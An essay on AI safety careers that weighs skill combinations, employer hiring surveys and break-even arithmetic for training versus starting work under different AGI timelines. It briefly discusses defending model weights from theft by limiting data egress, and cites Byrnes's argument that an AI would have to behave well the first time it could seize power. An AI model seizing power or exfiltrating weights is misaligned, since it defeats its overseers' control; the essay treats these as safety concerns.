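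Suppose a programme accepts 40 people, and three years later 24 of them work in government. If 16 of the 40 best rejected applicants do too, the programme has added about eight people, not 24. Even that estimate is shaky, because with so few people the 95% confidence interval for the 20-percentage-point difference between the groups runs from about −1 to 41, so the programme might have had no effect. Pooling five similar years would narrow the interval to roughly 10 to 30 points. The count would still not measure how much good the extra people did. That would require tracing particular decisions, such as a change to a test in a regulation, and asking those involved whether each would have happened without the extra people.

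An applicant can do a rougher version in an afternoon. They could ask a fellowship for the full list of one class from three or four years ago, rather than reading the profiles featured on its website, and look up where each person works now.

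## Other pairings, and roles where depth counts most

Employers in AI safety advertise for many skill pairings besides machine learning with policy. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Weronika Zurek, 2026) counts the skills wanted in AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Each posting has tags for its most important skills, usually one to three.

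Research and policy were the most common pairing, but they are also the two most common tags, so they would often appear together by chance. The last column shows how many postings would have had both tags if the two were unrelated.

| Pairing | Postings | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Research and policy | 414 | 383 |
| Research and software engineering | 362 | 326 |
| Software engineering and information security | 231 | 142 |
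| Research and information security | 192 | 294 |
| Operations and management | 153 | 98 |
| Research and management | 148 | 220 |

Employers who want security skills often want software engineering too, and those who want managers often want operations experience. They pair security or management with research less often than chance would suggest. The comparison is rough, partly because each posting has few tags, which probably lowers the figure for every pair. The tags also leave out secondary skills, and many senior jobs never appear on the job board.

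### Information security with machine learning

An AI company's security staff have to protect its models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. The company can't keep the weights offline, because its servers use them to respond to users.

One defence is to limit how fast data can leave those machines. Suppose the weights take up a terabyte. At 10 megabytes a second, a thief could copy them in about 28 hours, but at 100 kilobytes a second it would take 116 days. A security engineer can enforce the limit, but estimating how far a thief could compress the weights first takes some knowledge of machine learning. Compressing them to a quarter of their size would cut the 116 days to 29.

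Demand for security skills is high. Zurek found that 48.7% of 645 postings at six AI companies were tagged as security. But only 8% of the companies' postings combined security with research, while 20% combined it with software engineering. Most of these jobs therefore seem to suit a security specialist who writes good software and can ask colleagues about research topics such as compression.

The pairing with machine learning matters more to teams that test whether models can carry out cyberattacks. When a model fails to break into a network, the team has to work out whether the model lacks the ability or the test was set up badly. Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, does this kind of testing. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a mentorship programme for new AI safety researchers, counts Irregular among the field's successful organisations.

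### Chip hardware with arms-control verification

If governments agreed to limit the training of powerful AI, each would want to check that the others were complying. Chips are easier to inspect than software because inspectors can count them. Suppose a state declares 10,000 chips but has altered 100 of them to under-report what they compute. Inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip.

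Inspecting a chip is only useful if inspectors can recognise that it has been altered, and a chip engineer has to judge whether they can. Someone who knows arms control has to judge whether a state would let inspectors open the chip, and how they might find chips the state never declared. The two problems affect each other, because a check that requires less access is easier to negotiate but usually easier to cheat.

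There is little evidence of demand for this exact pairing. *Learn more context on large-scale risks from advanced AI*, a list of resources for newcomers, mentions that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, wanted someone with experience in both hardware engineering and project management to lead a technical AI governance project. That combination is related but doesn't include arms control. Lucid Computing, one of the start-ups on Kidd's list of AI security companies, works on verifying where AI chips are.

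Problem density could rise quickly if governments began negotiating an agreement, but nobody knows when they will. A chip engineer can wait in a well-paid job at a chip company, but an arms-control specialist who spends two years learning about chips has fewer alternatives if no agreement comes.

### Chinese language and politics with AI

Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, is for readers who need to know what Chinese companies and officials are doing about AI but can't read the original documents. Ding had published 361 issues by about the start of June 2026. That spring, its subjects ranged from the release of DeepSeek's V4 model to AI surveillance in Chinese universities (Ding, 2026). An earlier issue, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, covered Chinese safety testing. A translator who knew nothing about AI could translate a test plan well without noticing that it left out an important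 risk.

Employers say they want this combination. For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Benjamin Todd and a colleague surveyed leaders in AI safety about hiring. The 38 who responded found Mandarin speakers among the hardest people to hire. Around a billion people speak Mandarin, so the shortage must be of speakers who also know about AI safety and can take the jobs. Some government posts require a particular citizenship or a security clearance, which rules out many Mandarin speakers.

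Others are moving into Ding's niche. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) includes a contribution from Kristy Loke, a MATS research fellow who studies China's AI governance. *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter that the Australian think tank ASPI began in 2026, also tracks Chinese AI through primary sources. A newcomer would probably do better to cover one part of the subject, such as technical standards, than to start another general newsletter.

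### Communication with technical understanding

Robert Miles's YouTube channel is the best-known example of combining communication with technical understanding, but employers still report a shortage of people who can do both. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support people entering AI safety, list communications staff who can handle policy and research among the hardest people to find. The jobs are mostly at nonprofits. Zurek found that 21% of nonprofit postings were tagged as outreach, compared with 7% of all postings.

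The technical half of the pairing may not need much depth. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes a typical communications lead as someone who has made good content for particular audiences, run large projects and engaged seriously with AI safety. The description doesn't mention training models. This is similar to Screwtape's advice to add an amateur's grasp of a second subject to a professional skill.

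### Research with management

A research manager helps researchers plan projects, notice when they are stuck and finish on time. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Zurek's review of about three years of published evidence, describes research managers as particularly hard to find and adds that a good one needn't be a great researcher.

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), based on an earlier set of interviews for MATS, suggests why few people have both skills. Several growing organisations said they wanted managers with strong research vision, but had noticed that people with vision tended to be worse at compromise. They decided to put collaborative skills first because existing leaders could supply the vision. This apparent trade-off may partly be a selection effect, like the one between maths and verbal ability among students at a selective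 university.

MATS itself relies heavily on managers and organisers. A commenter on Kidd's post argued that this was its biggest problem, because almost none of its staff were great researchers, which made it harder for them to steer the programme. Kidd disagreed about the programme's direction and said that measures of participants' technical ability had consistently improved. But those measures can't show whether participants are working on the right problems, which was the critic's main concern.

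### Expertise from high-reliability engineering

Skills from an unrelated field can also be useful in AI safety. In 2021, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI complained that people worried about catastrophic AI risks had rejected the safety practices of other engineering professions. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), Steven Byrnes replied that some of those practices don't transfer, but that their purpose still applies.

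Byrnes has worked full time on AGI safety since 2021. Before that, he was a physicist at a firm that built missile guidance systems and a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He worked on early designs rather than finished hardware, and says he isn't really an expert in high-reliability engineering. But he thinks he is plausibly Pareto-best at understanding both that field and AGI safety.

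He says such engineers specify exactly what a device has to do and the conditions it will face, then build models that predict its performance from the properties of its parts. Their tests produce large amounts of data, which they compare with the predictions. If a device passes but behaves unexpectedly, they have still found a gap in their understanding. The solar probe component worked the first time, even though nobody could test it in the sun's atmosphere beforehand.

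Byrnes argues that nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs companies, because much of its value would come from doing things its designers hadn't thought of. The AI would also have to behave well the first time it could seize power, so developers would need to understand it well enough to predict its behaviour in situations they couldn't safely test. Byrnes doesn't know how they could do this, but he explains what an adequate safety case would require and why a longer list of rules wouldn't provide it.

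One reader thought engineers could still make AI highly reliable at narrow tasks, such as resisting certain kinds of hacking. Byrnes replied that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry track and still fail in cold rain. Another reader suggested borrowing methods for preventing industrial accidents, which specify the outcomes to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, without listing everything a system should do. That makes the specification shorter, but Byrnes's objection still applies, because nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI will even obey the law.

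Specialists in other fields can also apply their expertise to AI safety. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, draw on their experience of checking critical systems, such as aircraft flight control, to analyse AI developers' safety frameworks. Byrnes has less direct experience of that work, but he learned about it from colleagues while doing another job, so it took him very little extra effort. People entering AI safety may have similarly useful knowledge from an old job without thinking of it as a skill.

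### How Wentworth applied his own argument

Two years after publishing his argument about skill combinations, Wentworth used it to advise people on becoming independent researchers. He was working on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and the theory of agency (the study of what it means for something to have goals). He had left a data science job in late 2018, tried several things, and received his first research grant about a year later.

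In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth (2021) warns that people who look for a direction nobody has tried usually pick the most obvious one. He suggests that they apply knowledge other alignment researchers lack. He himself drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He thinks someone whose only tools are programming and some machine learning shouldn't be surprised if others have already had the same idea.

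The interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (Filan, 2022) shows where this led Wentworth. He and Filan discuss agency in *E. coli* bacteria, which find their way to sugar, and in financial markets. Neither has a brain, so both are useful for testing a theory of what counts as having goals.

Wentworth uses breadth differently here than in his 2019 post, which described combining two fields and looking for problems that needed both. He now starts with one problem and borrows from other fields to make progress on it. He needs to know some biology that other alignment researchers don't, but he doesn't have to be a better biologist than other biologists. He also says that nobody yet knows which mix of knowledge is right, which is a good reason for researchers to bring different mixes.

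An unusual background isn't enough for him, though. He wants applicants to explain what the field's most important problems are and how they plan to solve them. Independent researchers have no employer to set their direction, so they need the judgement to choose it themselves.

His account of funding is also out of date. In 2021 he said the main grantmaker complained of having too few good projects. By 2024, funders were telling yams and colleagues that they had plenty of talented applicants for independent research, and would rather see more proposals on a few established directions than many new directions.

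### Setting a research agenda

Depth matters most for the people who decide what a research team should work on. yams and colleagues call them Connectors, because they connect theory with experiments. They call people who run experiments quickly and learn from the results Iterators, and people who help others get more done through management and communication Amplifiers.

A Connector's judgement affects everything the team does. Suppose six researchers follow a direction with a 10% chance of success, when a better leader would have chosen one with a 20% chance and the same payoff. The better leader would double the team's expected results, which is like adding six researchers. The research manager in the earlier example added the equivalent of 1.2 researchers.

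This judgement takes a long time to develop. The interviewees said that Connectors read widely in the field and regularly argue with other researchers, who test and correct their ideas. Employers also find it hard to recognise Connectors in advance. In 2024, few organisations wanted to hire more Connectors without a strong record. Most small research groups already had one, usually the founder. One interviewee also complained that many people's big ideas weren't good.

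Views had shifted by late 2025, when MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. The report on the interviews describes research taste, the ability to choose promising projects and drop poor ones, as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach.

Some engineering jobs also require great depth. At AI companies, building safety measures into products means reducing harmful answers without making the model worse at following instructions, coding or getting facts right. This work takes senior software engineers, and the companies fill many of these jobs internally. Learning about policy would do little to help an outsider compete for one.

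### What employers say they lack

Five recent surveys and sets of interviews give an idea of the field's shortages.

| Source | Who answered | Hardest to find or most wanted |
|---|---|---|
| yams and colleagues, early 2024 | 31 researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts | Iterators, and Amplifiers at growing organisations |
| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | 38 leaders of AI safety organisations | Chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, European citizens who know about AI |
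| MATS, late 2025 | 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders | Senior researchers who can supervise others, people with government experience |
| Kairos and Constellation, April 2026 | About 30 senior leaders | Generalists, founders, communications staff, chiefs of staff, senior operations staff |
| BlueDot, undated | More than 10 hiring managers | People who can lead work independently |

The samples are small, and some of the same people may have answered more than once. Several of the organisations train newcomers, so they benefit if their trainees seem to be in short supply. BlueDot recommends its own course at the end of its article, and Kairos and Constellation were announcing a programme for generalists. None of the studies measured how long jobs stayed open or how much more employers would have had to pay to fill them.

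The clearest shortage is of senior people. Kairos and Constellation expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while growth estimates for the field imply only about 300 to 600 new jobs that year. Some people will take more than one fellowship, but there is plainly no lack of junior researchers. The MATS interviewees said that each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors, so organisations with no time to train people hire those who need little help. Learning a second skill at a junior level doesn't solve this problem.

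80,000 Hours was more encouraging, and concluded from its survey that people often don't need ten years' experience. Several leaders said that someone with one to three years of relevant experience could learn enough about AI safety from a course or fellowship, but they excluded technical research jobs. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* examined 69 postings. Only 11 gave a minimum number of years' experience, and the median among those was four.

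The shortages that look most like Wentworth's combinations are of Mandarin speakers who know about AI safety, communicators who understand research, and people with both technical and policy knowledge. But in many of these cases, employers want one professional skill and enough familiarity with AI safety to apply it. Someone who already has the professional skill can gain that familiarity much more easily than expertise in a second field.

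Generalist jobs are harder to classify. A chief of staff may have to manage people, plan projects and understand research in the same afternoon, so the job is awkward to split between specialists. Kairos and Constellation report that such openings can attract hundreds of applicants but often no more than five who combine general competence with commitment and enough knowledge of the field. In Zurek's data, 52% of 349 leadership postings listed management skill and under 9% listed research skill. These postings may be a poor guide to the top jobs, because employers fill many of those without advertising.

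Some jobs that seem to need a rare combination of skills may just be badly designed. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced people trying to enter the field and seven with organisation leaders and talent specialists. Five interviewees described postings that bundled several unrelated functions together because nobody was doing them. One organisation received 670 applications for one special projects job, and one candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. If employers can't find anyone with all the skills a bundled job requires, splitting it in two may work better than training people to do it.

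The evidence on founders is weaker still. Zurek's review found no solid evidence either way on whether AI safety has too few of them. Kidd argues that it does, partly because the cautious, theoretical people who worry most about AI rarely enjoy starting companies, though he acknowledges a conflict of interest because he founded an organisation himself. The same critic who questioned MATS's staffing agreed that more people should start organisations, but thought that founders also need their own well-developed view of the problem, or they will drift into selling AI companies whatever those companies want to buy. If both are right, good founders need an unusual combination of temperament and judgement.

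The engineer already has more than the four years of experience listed in the job postings that specified a number. But the MATS interviewees put most weight on having worked with a candidate directly, or on a recommendation from someone they trusted. Nobody in AI safety has worked with the engineer yet, so a few months on a project with a well-regarded researcher might help more than a course in a second subject.

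## Building skills first or working on the problem now

Any time the engineer spends on a course or a practice project is time away from an AI safety job. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much more useful the engineer would become and how many years they would have left to use what they learned. Many people in the field think AI could leave very few. 80,000 Hours thinks training can be worthwhile even then. According to its 2026 guide, someone with a five-year horizon would, "roughly speaking", get more done if they spent one year becoming 30% more productive for the next four.

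### The break-even rule

Suppose a person has T useful years left and produces one unit of good a year if they start work now, for a total of T. If they train for d years first, they produce nothing in that time and then 1 + g units a year, where g is the gain from training. Their total is (T − d)(1 + g), so training is better if

g > d / (T − d).

With five years left and one year of training, the gain has to be more than 25%. The guide's example of a 30% gain narrowly passes, because 4 × 1.3 is 5.2, while starting straight away gives 5.

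| Length of training | 3 useful years left | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20% | 11% | 5% | 2% |
| 1 year | 50% | 25% | 11% | 3% |
| 2 years | 200% | 67% | 25% | 7% |
| 6 years | Never | Never | 150% | 25% |

The required gain rises steeply as the training takes up more of the time left, so finishing a degree is much easier to justify than starting one. 80,000 Hours says people who finish college earn around 50% more than high school graduates. If output rises as much as pay, a four-year degree breaks even with 12 useful years left, because the eight years after the degree produce as much as 12 years without it. Caplan estimates that the final year raises pay by about 30%, so someone with only that year to go breaks even with about four years and four months left. If employers pay that 30% mostly for the diploma, though, it is a reason to finish only for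 people who want jobs that require one.

Many kinds of training include some useful work. If a trainee produces a fraction f of what they would produce in a job, d years of training lose them only (1 − f)d years of output, and the required gain falls in proportion. A policy fellow who is half as useful to officials as a permanent employee would need a one-year fellowship to yield a gain of 12.5% instead of 25%.

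People also learn on the job, so g has to be the gain over what they would have learned by working. 80,000 Hours compares two years at a nonprofit with two years at the consulting firm Deloitte followed by a move to the nonprofit. It recommends Deloitte only if the person would then enter the nonprofit at a significantly more senior level, because otherwise they would give up two years of impact for nothing.

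### How many useful years are left

Forecasts for advanced AI vary widely, partly because people are forecasting different things. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" is likely if models keep improving with computing power for another year or two. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the new research organisation Resolution, told Reed in an interview that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. In October, Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, wrote that we are already in the early stages of the singularity, a period of extremely fast change driven by AI.

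The philosopher Toby Ord expects it to take longer. In an interview with Wiblin, he gave 2038 as his median year for AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of scientific progress. He couldn't rule out that it would arrive within nine months, but thought that less likely. Amodei and Clark both work at Anthropic, so they see models before the public does, but they also have a commercial interest in people's expectations of how powerful AI will be.

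None of these dates is exactly T, because some human work will probably still matter after AI passes one of these thresholds, and AI may take over a particular skill well before then. 80,000 Hours expects the most consequential moments to come when people deploy truly advanced systems or sign key treaties, so being in a good position by then matters most.

The guide suggests estimating the time horizon in several scenarios and averaging them. Suppose the engineer gives a 50% chance to having three useful years left and a 50% chance to having 12. To break even, a year of training would have to produce a gain of 50% in the first case and 9% in the second. The engineer should average the years, not these percentages. That gives 7.5 useful years without training and 6.5 with it, so the required gain is about 15%.

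The calculation needs more care when training could last longer than the shorter scenario. Four years of training would leave no useful years in the first scenario and eight in the second, or four on average, so it would have to make the engineer about 88% more productive. Putting the average of 7.5 years into the rule would give 114%, because it would subtract four years from the first scenario, which has only three.

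### The dispute over PhDs

In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, argued that people were paying too much attention to median forecasts. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave July 2027 as the median date for AGI, but they also gave a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, six years away, and a 9% chance that it already existed. Leaving out the 9%, Lawsen divided 41 by the remaining 91 and got 45%. On that basis, a career delayed by six years keeps 45% of its value, so the delay is worthwhile if it makes the person a bit more than twice as effective.

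This calculation counts a delayed career at full value whenever AGI arrives after the six years are up, even though a person who started work in 2029 would have little time if AGI arrived in 2030. Suppose there is a 45% chance of AGI in 12 years and a 55% chance of AGI in three. Starting now gives about 7 useful years on average, and starting in six years gives 2.7. To make up for the delay, the person would have to become 2.6 times as effective, rather than 2.2 times.

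Lawsen warned that nobody can forecast AGI reliably and didn't base the argument on this calculation. The main argument was that personal fit matters much more than timelines, because PhDs vary enormously in supervision, coursework and the company of other researchers. Lawsen also argued that a PhD is more than a delay, because students often do real research, much as they would in a junior research job. Collin Burns, for example, had recently published a notable paper in the second year of a PhD. Some careers also require the degree, so skipping it leads to a different career rather than the same job six years sooner.

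Todd agreed with much of this in a comment on the post, but thought Lawsen had understated the reasons for urgency. He thought that shortening someone's median AGI timeline from 25 years to 20 would make little difference, but that the probability of AGI within ten years could matter a great deal. The break-even rule supports his view. For six years of training with no output, cutting the useful years from 25 to 20 raises the required gain from 32% to 43%, while cutting them from ten to eight raises it from 150% to 300%. If a PhD student produces half as much useful research as someone in a job, the 150% and 300% figures fall to 75% and 150%, which are still large.

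So the title of Lawsen's post is true for people who expect a few decades of useful work, but not for those who expect less than ten years. Even so, a student who has already started a PhD has an advantage over one who hasn't. As Lawsen pointed out, leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one, so the student can leave if AI progress speeds up.

### Is earlier work worth more?

Todd argued that work is worth more the earlier it happens, whereas the basic rule values a year of work equally whenever it happens. The AI safety community was probably growing by at least 40% a year in 2023. If timelines were short, he expected it to still be growing by 10 to 20% or more a year when the danger arrived. Work that helps the community grow is then roughly 10 to 20% more valuable for each year earlier it happens.

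To allow for this, we can divide the value of work by 1.15 for each year of delay, a 15% discount. With five years left and a year of training, a person who starts now gets 1 unit in the first year, then 0.87, 0.76, 0.66 and 0.57. The four years after training add up to 2.86, so training must raise the value of the person's work in those years by 1 divided by 2.86, or 35%, to make up for the lost first year. The 30% gain in the guide's example is then too small. At a 10% discount the required gain is about 31.5%, so 30% is still slightly too small. It is enough only if the discount is below about 7.7%.

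The table gives the gain needed from one year of training.

| Annual discount | 5 useful years left | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 11% | 3% |
| 10% | 31.5% | 17% | 11% |
| 15% | 35% | 21% | 15% |
| 25% | 42% | 29% | 25% |

With a 15% discount, the required gain is at least 15%, however long the person has left. For someone with decades left, the size of the discount therefore matters more than the exact date of AGI.

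Todd went further, suggesting that a year of labour now could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as one ten years from now, which implies a discount of 12 to 26% a year. He also pointed out that ten researchers working for ten years can achieve far more than 100 working for one, because each result builds on earlier ones. People may also have more influence if AI arrives soon, when fewer others are working on the problem. Someone who thinks short, medium and long timelines are equally likely might therefore want about 70% of the community's effort to go to the short ones.

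Lawsen agreed that this was worth including, but replied that the original post had also skipped several things that point the other way:

- Work after AGI probably isn't worthless.
- A PhD mainly replaces a person's most junior years of work, and doesn't push their whole career back.
- People working shortly before AGI will know much more about what it will look like.
- Research leaders may become more useful as the field grows, if most of the newcomers need direction.

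Todd accepted that work could become more valuable closer to the critical period. The low output of junior years is especially important because it reduces what a newcomer gives up by training first. Suppose a newcomer would produce only half a unit in their first year, and a year of training would let them skip that stage. They then give up half a unit, and with a 15% discount the required gain falls from 35% to about 18%.

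The right discount probably depends on the job. The 2026 guide says that communicators and movement builders have stronger reasons for urgency because the results of their work compound, while in alignment research the total done before AGI matters most. This differs a little from Todd's earlier point about the order of research, since later researchers also build on early results. But a discount based on the growth of the field clearly fits a fieldbuilder better than a senior researcher, because most new arrivals are juniors who need supervision. For a newcomer who can't yet get a job in the field, the discount hardly matters, because a year of training takes them away from little useful work.

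### Planning for one timeline

Ryan Kidd of MATS noticed people hearing about AI risk, coming to believe in short timelines and dropping everything to work on projects that might pay off quickly. Many of them had too little research experience to make much difference in that time. In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, Kidd suggests that they write down how likely AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, what they would do if they were certain of each date, and how much each plan would reduce the risk. They should then follow the plan with the highest impact after weighting it by the chance of that date. ("Argmax" means the option that gives the highest value, and the "~" means approximately.)

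Taken literally, this counts a plan's value only if the date it was made for turns out to be right. Suppose the three dates have probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and the plans have these invented values.

| Plan made for | AGI in 2027 | AGI in 2032 | AGI in 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2032 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2042 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Counting each plan's value only in the world it was designed for gives 0.8, 1.6 and 1.4, so the plan for 2032 scores highest. Counting each plan's value in every world gives 2.6, 2.4 and 1.8, so the plan for 2027 scores highest, because it still does some good if AGI comes later. Kidd recognised the problem and recommended blending plans. Some projects that could produce results soon are also good preparation for longer research careers.

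Several readers thought Kidd's exercise would lead people to train for too long. One said newcomers tend to overestimate how many years of experience they need. A few people had made useful contributions within their first year, though they generally had a background in machine learning or AI. The same reader thought it was more useful to be one of 300 researchers than one of 1,500. Another reader had met many people who planned a PhD because they assumed they could do nothing if AGI came soon, and thought they were overlooking work outside research, such as governance and outreach.

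That second reader also noted that forecasts had kept getting shorter and advised people to allow for this. But as Kidd says, a person who can predict which way their estimate will move should change it now. Anyone who has already made that change has no reason to shorten their estimate again.

Another weakness is that the exercise assumes the estimates won't change as the person follows the plan. One reader pointed out that some plans produce better information than others. Someone who has never tried research learns far more about their fit from a three-month project than from three more months of coursework. So even people who will probably need more training have a good reason to try the work early.

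Another reader used the mathematical rule of exploring for roughly the first 37% of the available time before committing to anything. If dangerous AI was 15 years away, that meant five or six years of exploring. But after counting past work as a software engineer, the reader had about three years of exploring left, and after also counting a computer science degree, less than one. The rule assumes that options appear one at a time and that a person can't go back to an earlier one, which doesn't describe most careers well.

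### A sum in favour of waiting

In June 2026, a first-year university student posted a similar calculation on the EA Forum. The student compared moving quickly into technical research with staying at university to build foundations, and gave short and medium timelines a 50% chance each.

| | Short timelines | Medium timelines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Invest | 0 | 50 | 25 |

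The arithmetic is correct. If p is the chance of short timelines, sprinting is better when 5p + 2(1 − p) is greater than 50(1 − p), which happens when p is above about 91%. The student concluded that even someone 80% sure of short timelines should invest.

Almost all of this comes from the figure of 50, which makes the investor 25 times as effective as the sprinter in the same world. The conclusion changes quickly as the payoff shrinks.

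| Investor's payoff under medium timelines | Sprinting is better if the chance of short timelines is above |
|---|---|
| 50 | 91% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 4 | 29% |

80,000 Hours thinks that people's output rises by a factor of two to five over a career. Multiplying the sprinter's 2 by that factor gives the investor between 4 and 10, in which case someone who is 80% sure of short timelines should sprint. Richard Ngo's very uncertain guess of more than ten times would give the investor more than 20, close to the 22 at which investing becomes better. It is also odd that the sprinter achieves less when there is more time. The student explains this by saying that sprinters use up their savings without building deep foundations, but many would presumably keep their jobs and go on learning.

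The student said that the numbers were made up and that readers should use their own. The useful part of the essay is its advice to consider how much one could achieve in each world as well as how likely each world is. A first-year student may well be right to stay at university, since they have few skills to apply to the problem now. The engineer, with five years' experience, would have a much higher figure than 5 in the top row.

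### If impact comes in short windows

Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, thinks most career planning assumes the wrong pattern of impact. In *Policy career planning in the age of imminent superintelligence*, posted in August 2026, he describes an ordinary career as having perhaps 2 "impact points" a year for more than 30 years. In the run-up to superintelligence, he thinks most of a person's impact comes in a few short periods that they can't reliably predict. He considers the next one to four years critical and thinks a six-year PhD "seems insane" on those assumptions.

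Wildeford draws a comparison with March 2020, when governments suddenly had to respond to COVID-19. Some of the people who mattered most had spent years writing pandemic plans, while others had no special preparation but were in the right place and reacted quickly. Wildeford therefore recommends doing useful policy work now, keeping the contacts and flexibility to respond in a crisis, and reconsidering one's plans every few months.

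A short window is a reason to avoid training only if it is likely to open soon. If it is equally likely to open at any time in the next five years, a year of training has a 20% chance of missing it, and the required gain is still 25%. If the only important window opens in the next two years, a year of training misses it half the time and must double the person's effectiveness to be worthwhile. If it opens in the last three of the five years, a year of training now carries no risk of missing it. 80,000 Hours' view that the biggest moments will come with the deployment of truly advanced systems is closer to this last case, but the federal bills of late 2026 suggest that some windows are already open.

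It also matters whether someone can pause their training when a brief opportunity to do safety work comes up. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors took about two weeks to get from an outline to a draft. It is easy to take that long off from an evening course, but not from a full-time course in another country.

### How long a second skill takes

Wildeford says that most people who read such an argument panic and conclude that they couldn't be relevant within a year. Wildeford disagrees, having seen many people in policy go from knowing very little to being top experts in some niche within 12 months. Many policy problems are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start. In a few months, a focused person can read nearly everything ever written about some of them.

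This is plausible for knowledge. Suppose a newcomer works full time for a year on a two-year-old problem, and the existing experts have spent one day a week on it since it appeared. The newcomer has put in about 240 days and each expert about 96. But the experts may also have contacts and a reputation, which take longer to build. An official can't judge someone's knowledge of a subject that almost nobody understands. Wildeford is also describing people who succeeded. Nobody has counted those who spent a year on a niche and found that no one wanted their advice, or that events had made it irrelevant.

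Older fields take far longer to master. Anders Ericsson's research suggests that world-class performance in chess, music or science usually takes 10 to 30 years of focused practice. Someone who wants to combine machine learning with cryptography therefore needs much more time to master the second field than someone who wants to combine it with auditing AI developers, a job that barely existed two years ago.

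Daniel Ziegler's six weeks of study before joining OpenAI are the best-known example of fast learning in AI safety. *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) explains that he had a computer science degree from MIT and had begun a PhD in machine learning at Stanford before dropping out, although 80,000 Hours describes him as fresh out of college. He read one or two papers a day and sometimes spent 12 hours a day writing code to reproduce a few of them. Six weeks of study at ten hours a day, six days a week, would be 360 hours, or about a fifth of a working year.

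Ziegler had less experience of machine learning than this background suggests, as he said that practising the algorithms was almost his first serious project in the subject. He advised starting with the work itself and learning the missing mathematics along the way. Catherine Olsson, the other guest, had left a PhD in computational neuroscience with a master's degree and joined OpenAI as a software engineer. Both expected that others could follow them, but they had each got the job they wanted, and they were speaking in 2018, when far fewer people were competing for these jobs.

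Ziegler was also preparing only for an interview, and did most of his learning on the job, while he was already doing useful work. Someone with five useful years left needs a gain of only 2.4% to make up for six weeks of training. People who can get hired with a few weeks of preparation should therefore nearly always prefer that to a longer course. For the engineer, who already has the harder half of the skills, spending six weeks reading draft laws and writing about them would be a quick way to test whether a policy employer is interested. A lawyer with no programming experience could not expect to become a research engineer nearly as quickly.

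### Value drift

All these calculations assume that people will do the work they trained for. Some don't, because they change their minds about what matters or because a comfortable job makes the old plan less attractive. *Empirical data on value drift* (Joey, 2018) defines value drift as becoming less motivated to do altruistic things, which doesn't include switching to a different cause. A plan to save money and give it away later, for instance, works only if the saver still wants to give it away when the time comes.

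Joey looked at a group of people involved in effective altruism and found that roughly half had drifted within five years. Most of those Joey talked to had previously been very confident that they would stay altruistic. There was no single cause, but many had been through a major life change, such as starting work, moving city, marrying or having children. The sample wasn't random, because it included only people Joey could keep track of, and it was too small to show modest differences between groups.

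*More empirical data on 'value drift'* (Todd, 2020) reviewed the available drop-out estimates, including several unpublished ones and a new one for people who had attended a weekend event in 2014. The new samples had lower drop-out rates than the earlier estimates, and Todd concluded that highly engaged people drop out less often than he had thought. A reader pooled the five-year rates from the surveys that gave a sample size and estimated an average of about 23%, with a 90% interval of roughly 5% to 41%. That interval is too wide to show whether drop-out is rare or common. When the reader allowed for engagement, the estimates were 7% for highly engaged people and 38% for the rest, but these changed a lot with the statistical method.

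Drop-out is also an imperfect measure of value drift. People who stop attending effective altruist events and answering surveys may still care as much as before, and some may be working on AI safety.

Value drift makes delay more expensive, because a person who postpones useful work may never do it. It has the same effect as a discount, even if people who train are no more likely to drift than people who start work immediately. With five useful years left, a year of training needs these gains:

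| Share of people who drift within five years | Required gain |
|---|---|
| 7% (highly engaged) | 26% |
| 23% (pooled estimate) | 28% |
| 38% (less engaged) | 32% |
| 50% (Joey's group) | 35% |

Drift hardly changes the decision for highly engaged people, but for others it matters about as much as Todd's argument about the growth of the field. The two effects add up, so the pooled drift estimate together with a 15% discount raises the required gain to about 39%.

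The loss is greater still if the training itself makes drift more likely. Adekoya and colleagues think this is a significant danger for people who take jobs outside effective altruism to build career capital, and that advisers give it too little attention. It is hard to judge when to come back, and coming back is always risky, so people may do it late or never. One reader of their essay described someone who earns six figures in technology and settles for donating because changing careers would involve too many tedious steps. If a few exceptional people account for most of the impact, losing even a small share of them could do serious damage.

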